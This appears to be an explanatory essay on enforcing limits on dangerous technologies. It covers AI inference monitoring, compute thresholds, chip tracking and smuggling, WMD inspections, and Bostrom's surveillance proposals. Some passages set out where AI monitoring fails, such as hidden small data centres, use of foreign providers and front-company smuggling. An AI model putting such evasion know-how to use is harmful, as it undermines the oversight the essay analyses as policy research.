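Belgium's data protection authority has objected to FATCA on these grounds. Many of those affected are "accidental Americans", who have American citizenship, often because they were born in the US, but no real ties to the country. In 2023 the authority called the transfers of data to the US disproportionate because they covered nearly all Belgian-Americans, most of whom posed no risk of tax evasion, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium ordered to stop 'illegal' sharing of 'Accidental Americans' tax data*. A court annulled the decision for insufficient reasoning. The authority reached the same conclusion in 2025, as Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* reports.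 A Belgian court has since asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the transfers are compatible with the GDPR, according to Mayer Brown's *EU Court of Justice to Examine GDPR Compliance of FATCA-Related Bank Data* (2026).

Governments may also find new uses for the data. In September 2026 an American appeals court upheld an order that stops the IRS from sharing taxpayer data on a massive scale with the immigration enforcement agency, as Cohn (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks IRS from sharing taxpayer info with ICE*. Without the order, honest tax returns could have helped the government deport the people who filed them. Supporters of transparency also want the data used more widely, for different reasons. Parrinello recommends loosening some of the rules that restrict the exchanged data to tax purposes, and eventually building a global register of assets. The register would make shell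 companies less useful, but a government could also use it to learn a great deal about opponents it wanted to punish.

### Could AI companies monitor customers as banks do?

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers how governments could regulate inference, the running of an AI model after its training, and draws three lessons from FATF's system:

- Checking customers and transactions on a huge scale is feasible if the law clearly identifies the intermediaries. For AI, these would be the cloud and model companies that handle users' requests.
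- Regulators should adjust the thresholds for reporting over time instead of fixing them in legislation.
- International institutions are needed to contain evasion. Money-laundering control has FATF, its reviews and a network of financial intelligence units. Without an equivalent, AI users could simply move to a provider in another country.

The first lesson shows that such monitoring can operate, but not that it prevents much crime. Some AI rules would resemble tax reporting, because a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer used. But deciding whether a question about viruses comes from a student or a terrorist is closer to judging whether a payment is suspicious. Requests to AI models may also reveal more than a bank balance does, since people ask about their health, relationships and politics. Ansari notes that monitoring each request raises more serious privacy problems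 than monitoring a training run.

Monitoring by an intermediary also fails when there is no independent intermediary. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs models on its own computers, none was adequate and 17 were ineffective. A cloud company likewise cannot monitor someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The Isle of Man clients also had no independent monitor, because they controlled the firms that reported on them.

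Tax enforcement can also tolerate missing a much larger share of violations than controls on deadly pathogens can. A hidden account may turn up in next year's report, and the owner then owes back taxes and a penalty. Governments have identified at least €135 billion in tax, interest and penalties through information exchange and related measures, including voluntary disclosure, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*. Closing 70 per cent of the gap within a few years is therefore a success. But if ten groups a year tried to release a deadly pathogen and the authorities had a 70 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of a year without a release would be only about 3 per cent, unless some of the missed attempts failed by themselves.

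## Can enforcement work by controlling scarce equipment?

Foreign banks report on their American customers because they need access to the American financial system. People who build weapons or AI models also depend on equipment or materials that are hard to get. If only a few suppliers have them, inspectors can watch the suppliers and leave most other people alone. Governments have treaties on three kinds of weapons of mass destruction, and the ingredients for these weapons range from very scarce metals to germs that reproduce.

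### Counting plutonium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. Those members must accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A plant's operator declares how much nuclear material came in, how much went out and how much remains. Inspectors check these figures by counting fuel rods and measuring samples, and they seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, about what a country would need for a first bomb. Radioactivity makes the material easier to detect, and inspectors can collect stray particles from surfaces with cotton swabs.

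This accounting covers only what a state declares. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found none missing. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with electromagnets. The United States had given up this inefficient method after the Second World War, so few exporters watched for the equipment. Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council forced it to accept much wider searches. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples there, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

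### Chemicals and germs

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, pesticides or medicines, so governments cannot keep them scarce. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead requires member states to declare their weapons and the factories that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the weapons being destroyed and visit some of the factories. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the weapons declared up to then, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member may also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

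Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries took away and destroyed, but inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint inquiry by the UN and the inspectors' organisation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the inquiry. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which cities everywhere use to clean drinking water. The convention removed most of a large arsenal, but its inspectors could not find all of the rest or punish its use.

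The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, only a small support office. Counting stocks of microbes would not help much, because someone can take a few cells from a culture without anyone noticing and grow as many more as they like. Laboratories also make vaccines with the same freezers and fermenters that a weapons program would use. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

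The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its secret germ-weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's government did not admit the truth until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Western governments learned about the programme mainly from defectors.

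About thirty countries run nuclear power stations but only nine states have nuclear weapons, which suggests that controlling scarce material helps. Scarcity is not the only reason, since many of the other countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. But Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union, which all broke the rules, were states that controlled their own territory. Iraq and Syria declared only part of their programmes to inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send to the Soviet Union.

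### Who makes AI chips?

Training an AI model on huge amounts of data takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the main suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory itself.

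The United States uses this chain to influence companies abroad. Chip factories around the world need American tools and software, and the US government claims legal authority over many advanced chips made with them, even if a Taiwanese factory sells the chips to a buyer in a third country. American police cannot raid the factory, but it would struggle to operate without its American suppliers.

Advanced chips, like plutonium, are extremely hard to make, but they are much harder to inspect. Companies buy them by the million for lawful purposes, and the chips give off no radiation. An inspector who finds one also has to work out what it has been used to compute.

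### Compute thresholds and proposed treaties

Most rules and proposals for AI use a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies, measured in single calculations called floating-point operations (FLOP). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, until the next president revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that companies supplied, and neither government had an independent technical way to check them.

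Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four specify a compute threshold. Two of these would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁷. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would halt training above 10²⁵. The strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would monitor training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴. It would also monitor any group of more than about 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

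The threshold determines how small a site inspectors have to find. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. A training run of C operations on n chips therefore takes about C/(n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds. The table gives this time for three thresholds, and the power such a site draws.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
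|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

To enforce a ban on computations above 10²⁷ operations, inspectors mostly have to find sites as large as 100,000 chips. If the limit is 10²⁴, a site with 100 chips could also break the ban if its owner is willing to wait ten months. A stricter treaty therefore covers more of the dangerous work but is much easier to break unnoticed.

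### Monitoring the chips that inspectors know about

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such an agreement into three tasks:

- Inspectors must stop anyone from misusing monitored chips.
- They must track new chips so that every one goes to a monitored site.
- They must find existing chips that somebody has hidden.

At a monitored site, inspectors could watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared calculation to check the results. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient. They also think the method would still work with a lower threshold, though at a higher cost, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which might stop inspectors long before technical ones do, and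 they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors.

Some proposals would build the controls into the chips so that fewer inspectors are needed. Ansari describes a design with thousands of tiny circuits, each holding an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 chip. But nobody has a working prototype, and one estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Ansari finds that the devices a treaty would need most are generally the least ready. He argues that they don't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves visible traces, as it is meant to with an IAEA seal.

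Chip production is concentrated enough that new chips are relatively easy to track. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging to its final site, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody today could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips.

Tracking would still have to be very reliable. About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, and 10,000 of them, or one in every 2,000, could reach the EU's threshold in about a month if they were as fast as an H100. A system that lost track of one chip in a thousand could therefore miss two groups of that size. The reliability needed is less demanding than stopping 99.99 per cent of attacks, but far beyond what tax or drug enforcement has achieved.

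### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and subpoenas would do better. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further work.

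Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for such a small building. The chillers for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket roof, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, so 10 megawatts is only a rough limit for detection.

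Electricity records have a similar weakness. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and inspectors could plausibly visit each of them. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Sites are even harder to find if their owners hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

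Hidden chips pose a problem resembling the one in Iraq, where the inspectors' accounts were correct but covered only what they had been told about. Inspectors of AI chips would have an advantage if they could track all new chips, because they would need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, and those chips would slowly wear out and become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals nevertheless pay more attention to controlling monitored chips than to finding hidden ones.

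### How have export controls on chips worked?

No country has agreed to chip inspections of this kind, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports and other fragments. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for one training site barely large enough for satellites to detect.

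Chip smuggling continues. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Senators also asked about its sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the government had told the company (Gioino 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Chip sellers are more tempted than most banks to overlook a doubtful customer, because a single order can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

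American prosecutors have charged eleven people in four chip-smuggling cases since November 2025, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). The cases involve roughly $974 million in chips, servers and payments, and follow a common pattern of front companies, false paperwork and shipment through third countries. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that money would buy about 32,000 chips, less than a quarter of the middle estimate for the number smuggled in 2024 alone. Prosecutors have therefore probably reached only a minority of the trade, although the two figures cover different periods.

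In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Dennis puts the value of the servers that went to China at $510 million. In the newest case, which is still only an accusation, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of a technology company's owner, who the FBI says sold to the Chinese government.

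Violating export controls can already bring up to 20 years in prison, but the chance of detection is the weaker part of the deterrent. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, had about $191 million for all its work in the 2024 budget year, and Grunewald and Fist noted that it had a single export-control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. A proposal to cut its budget drew objections from both parties, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Some former officials allege that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, as CBS News reports in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The government has raised penalties but slowed the training it offers to exporters, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export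 Control Penalties*. This may do more to punish honest companies that misunderstand a rule than to deter smugglers who expect to escape detection.

Some chips reach Chinese companies without being smuggled. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States obtained advanced chips and that some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that sellers need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in the rules may have let such companies buy chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials deny the gap existed.

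A Chinese company can also use chips abroad over the internet, without importing them. In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent out computing power (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The bureau has extended its rules from chips to subsidiaries and then to rented computers as the trade moved, much as drug authorities add each new substance to their lists after chemists have begun to sell it.

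The controls still have some effect despite leakage. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive irregularly and come without the maker's support, and a company that cannot buy 100,000 chips openly will find it hard to assemble them in one place. The controls also depend on US policy, which still lets Nvidia sell China the H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, on a case-by-case basis. The restrictions also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken American control of the supply chain.

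### Two bills against smuggling

The Chip Security Act would require some way to detect the diversion of exported AI chips. Inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips themselves could qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account.

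On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach this bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, Congress had not voted on the package.

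The bill's details may matter as much as its passage. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a commentary by a blogger without legal training, examines a March 2026 version of the bill. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and listed "periodic" inspections as one acceptable method. Rehman objects that a company could move chips around if it knew when inspectors were coming. Nuclear inspectors partly address this problem by arriving at short notice.

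The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. It is not among the three bills in the defence package. Rewards could help with the hardest of the three tasks, since a hidden data centre needs electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Rewards would work less well in a country that treats such informants as spies.

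### How can a chip prove where it is?

A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A computer at a known place can use this limit to work out the maximum distance to a chip. The computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key that never leaves the chip, and sends back the result. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × t kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back.

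Suppose a chip should be in Singapore, and a computer there sends it a message and gets a reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres, so it cannot be in China. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed it up to make the chip seem nearer. Checks from several computers narrow the area further.

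A slow reply proves little, because ordinary internet traffic can also cause delays. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight. The method therefore works well across an ocean but badly near a border, where moving a chip 100 kilometres adds about one millisecond to the signal's round trip, which normal variation can hide. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key. A disconnected chip does not reply at all, so officials learn that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone.

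Location checks would mainly make it harder to sell a chip lawfully in one country and then move it to another. They would not reveal what the chip is calculating or who is using it over the internet. But they are much less intrusive than reading users' requests, because they only measure how far away a machine is.

### Why may chip controls be temporary?

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics and has changed slowly, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls quickly because researchers find better ways to train models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

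At that rate, an ability that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take only 1,000 a little over two years from now, with training of the same length. Satellites would usually miss a site of that size, though they can usually detect one with 10,000 chips. Estimates of the time needed for this tenfold drop range from about 17 months to almost four years. If chips with built-in limits take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, the computing power needed for a given ability could fall about 300-fold in that time. Chips also get faster, so the same work fits into smaller buildings.

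Progress may have sped up since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied OpenAI's records of its base models' error in predicting unseen text. It calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figure does not separate better methods from larger training runs, but the usual relationship between computing power and error would have predicted a slowdown.

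Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts do this whenever a model reaches a given score with less computing power than before. But every reduction brings more sites under the rule, including smaller ones that are harder to find, and covers more harmless work. Ordinary gaming chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten exclude from their analysis, would also become relevant if the threshold were low enough.

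Open-weight models also weaken chip controls, because a user who downloads one does not need to train a model. A model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive. If the developer later discovers that the model can help someone make a weapon, it can remove the model from its website but cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

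The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs recommend keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as alternatives.

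They are concerned with national security and do not show that any of these companies' models is dangerous. But they warn that removing the models later would take years. That warning is about known companies that would obey an American court, and nobody could expect a court order to remove a model from unknown users around the world.

### How much would a delay be worth?

Better training methods help large developers as well as small ones. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips may be able to match today's best model in a few years, but by then a company with a million chips will probably have something much more capable. Running thousands of copies of a large model at once also takes many chips. Controlling large sites could therefore still limit who has the most powerful systems. This matters most if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as in a race between two states.

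Chip controls help less if the danger begins once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. For that kind of danger, chip controls can delay widespread access to the ability but probably cannot prevent it.

As a rough estimate of the delay, suppose the best lawful models take 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and the largest undetected site has 1,000 chips, which can do 10²⁵ FLOP in ten months. The hidden developer then has a hundredth of the computing power. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of a hundred in about four and a half years. If it halves every two months, the same fall takes about thirteen months.

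A delay of a few years would be valuable if governments and companies used it to develop vaccines, repair vulnerable software or make DNA suppliers check their orders. But the estimate assumes the hidden developer has to train a model from scratch. If a lawful developer releases an equally capable model for download after six months, the delay is only six months, however well inspectors control the chips. To achieve the longer delay, a treaty would also have to restrict the release of dangerous models before the first one is released. Inspectors could apply that rule to the few developers with very large sites.

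## What would near-complete prevention cost in privacy and liberty?

Inspectors can control plutonium or AI chips by watching the few places that have them. That stops working if a dangerous technique needs only things found in ordinary homes and workplaces. The authorities would then have to find attackers and stop them before they act, because punishment won't deter some who are willing to die. Since anyone could be preparing an attack, the only sure way to notice every preparation would be to watch everyone.

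How closely authorities must watch people depends on the technique. Bostrom asks how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from lawful activity. Without looking inside every house, police might find someone who needs a year and a large furnace, but they would have little chance of finding someone who needs only an afternoon at a kitchen table.

### The High-tech Panopticon

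In the eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, where a guard could look into any cell but the prisoners could not tell when the guard was looking. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that has microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby.

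If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone, an inspector or the police. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that other sensors already monitor, including most buildings and vehicles.

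Bostrom's scheme includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised recording, and the authorities get the original only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. These measures limit who sees a recording but don't stop the tag from making it. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the cameras can see what people type and read.

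Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder that people could use it for other purposes. He also ties the need for it mainly to Type-1 vulnerabilities, where individuals can easily cause mass destruction. Even then, his argument supports only the ability to stop acts that almost everyone condemns. A government that used the tags to suppress an unpopular religion could not justify this by citing the danger of easily made nuclear weapons, although the same cameras could be used for both.

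People could lose liberty long before anyone knows of a specific danger. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger then explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments might have only hours or days to respond, but a prevention system would take years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused, while accepting that this would make oppression more likely.

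### Could the world afford it?

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the system cost about US$140 per person a year. That price is illustrative, not an estimate of what the equipment would cost. For 8.3 billion people, it comes to about $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1 per cent of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output is above $200 trillion and the share is below 0.6 per cent.

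The figure Bostrom published in 2019 was correct at the time only at purchasing power parity. At market rates, the share was about 1.2 per cent. The sum is less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces, and Bostrom thinks savings on ordinary crime might cover it.

Poor countries would find the same price much harder to pay. In a country with output of $700 per person, $140 is a fifth of output. Since the system has to cover every country, richer countries would probably have to pay for poorer ones. But if equipment gets cheap enough, cost is unlikely to prevent universal surveillance.

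### Huemer's argument that freedom becomes dangerous

The philosopher Michael Huemer is a libertarian who until recently saw no very strong argument against that view. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, describes one that he finds hard to answer. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Human extinction would be enormously bad, because it would prevent all future lives.
2. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects with less money, time and skill.
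3. Nearly every technology that can do great good can also do great harm.
4. People are so diverse that, among 8 billion, at least one would choose to destroy everything.
5. A free society does not watch people closely enough to stop that person.

If technology keeps advancing, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply, and a free society will not survive long after that. To show why even small risks matter, Huemer supposes humanity could last another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

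Huemer considers restricting only the most dangerous technologies, but doubts that governments could identify them all in time. He also considers better defences, but objects that destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, for example, the United States could build additional missiles for less than the Soviet Union would have had to spend to intercept them. That leaves constant monitoring, which he says should apply especially to government officials, though he asks readers for a better idea.

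One reader suggested making people more moral, through genetic changes or upbringing. Huemer replied that evolution and culture already discourage suicide and murder, which makes them rare but not rare enough. If 8 billion people could each end the world, keeping the annual risk at 1 per cent would require the average person to have about a one in 800 billion chance of doing so each year. By comparison, the American murder rate in 2025 was about one in 24,000.

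The second premise is too weak to support the conclusion. Tools can get more powerful and cheaper for a very long time without giving one person the power to kill everyone. The same progress also improves defences, and defence is not always more expensive than attack. Huemer uses the hijacked airliners of 9/11 to show how a useful technology can become a weapon, but a locked cockpit door costs far less than an airliner and makes that attack much harder to repeat. Future weapons may not all have such cheap defences, so the argument gives a reason to worry, but it does not show that catastrophe is inevitable.

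### Why would every country have to take part?

An engineered virus can spread from a country without surveillance to all the countries with surveillance. Because of this weakest-link problem, Bostrom would not exempt even a well-governed state whose constitution protects privacy. He calls such a state a "delinquent member of the international community". A German court that struck down the tags would protect Germans' rights but expose Brazilians and Indonesians to a risk they had not accepted.

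That conclusion depends on how far the harm spreads. If a weapon could destroy only one city and was too large to move, each country could decide how much risk to accept in exchange for more freedom. Bostrom also accepts other mechanisms if they prevent misuse with almost perfect reliability. A country that could keep an essential ingredient out of private hands might not need the cameras.

Other states could not easily force a great power to comply. Bostrom notes that, under the vulnerable world hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the system on everyone else in an emergency. Billions of people would then live under surveillance they had never voted for and could not vote to end.

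### A thousand innocent people for each dangerous one

Suppose that one in a million people is dangerous, in line with Bostrom's guess, or 8,000 of the world's 8 billion. Suppose also that a screening system flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about 8 million innocent ones, so a flagged person would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous.

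The table shows what happens if detection stays at 99 per cent and the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 |

The ratio gets worse if dangerous people are rarer. With 80 of them in the world instead of 8,000, a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 100,000 innocent suspects for each dangerous person.

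The system also misses 80 of the 8,000. If each of those 80 makes one attempt in an eighty-year life, about one attempt a year still gets through. Catching more of them usually means treating weaker signs as suspicious, which causes more false alarms.

A second check that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes would cut the number of innocent people under suspicion from 8 million to about 8,000, alongside 7,841 dangerous people. But the mistakes are probably related. A novelist who reads about plague and buys laboratory glassware for a photograph might look suspicious to both the software and the officer. Officers would also have to look more closely at the 8 million innocent people to clear them.

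These figures are for a single screening, but the freedom tag would watch people all the time. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people each day, it would flag about 31 per cent of humanity, or 2.4 billion people, at least once in a year. Reviewing 8 million recordings a day for ten minutes each would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which is a number governments could hire. The harm to those flagged would depend on whether the officer only watched a recording or sent the police.

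### Which liberties would people lose?

Private conversation would be the most obvious loss, because a tag records everyone near its wearer, including patients with their doctors and defendants with their lawyers. Courts have objected to much less intrusive surveillance. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to private life by requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages. The judges reasoned that weakening encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for everyone.

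Writers could still hide their names from readers, but not from the authorities, whose cameras would have recorded them typing. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous election leaflets, partly because anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions from retaliation. Bostrom likewise warns that people with unusual lifestyles or beliefs might lose the protection of anonymity.

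Restrictions on research and publication could begin without camera surveillance. American law already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from public debate. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

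Applying such a rule to biology would affect far more people, because findings that help someone design a pathogen may also help others make a vaccine. Officials would have to stop some researchers from publishing and could not fully explain why, so the public could not easily tell a necessary ban from one that protected officials from embarrassment.

For most people, the freedom to own equipment matters less. Bostrom suggests licensing amateur biologists, and wants a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order so that individuals do not need their own machines. He doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as glow-in-the-dark house plants, are worth the risk. These rules would inconvenience some hobbyists and small laboratories but leave most people alone. Similar rules would affect far more people if the dangerous ingredients were everyday materials such as glass,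 metal and batteries.

Detention on suspicion would be the heaviest burden on any one person. Bostrom mentions a policy of jailing anyone judged, from "unreliable indicators", to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had burned, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone preferred letting ten guilty people escape to letting one innocent person suffer. The screening in the example would not meet even Bostrom's 1 per cent threshold, because only one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous.

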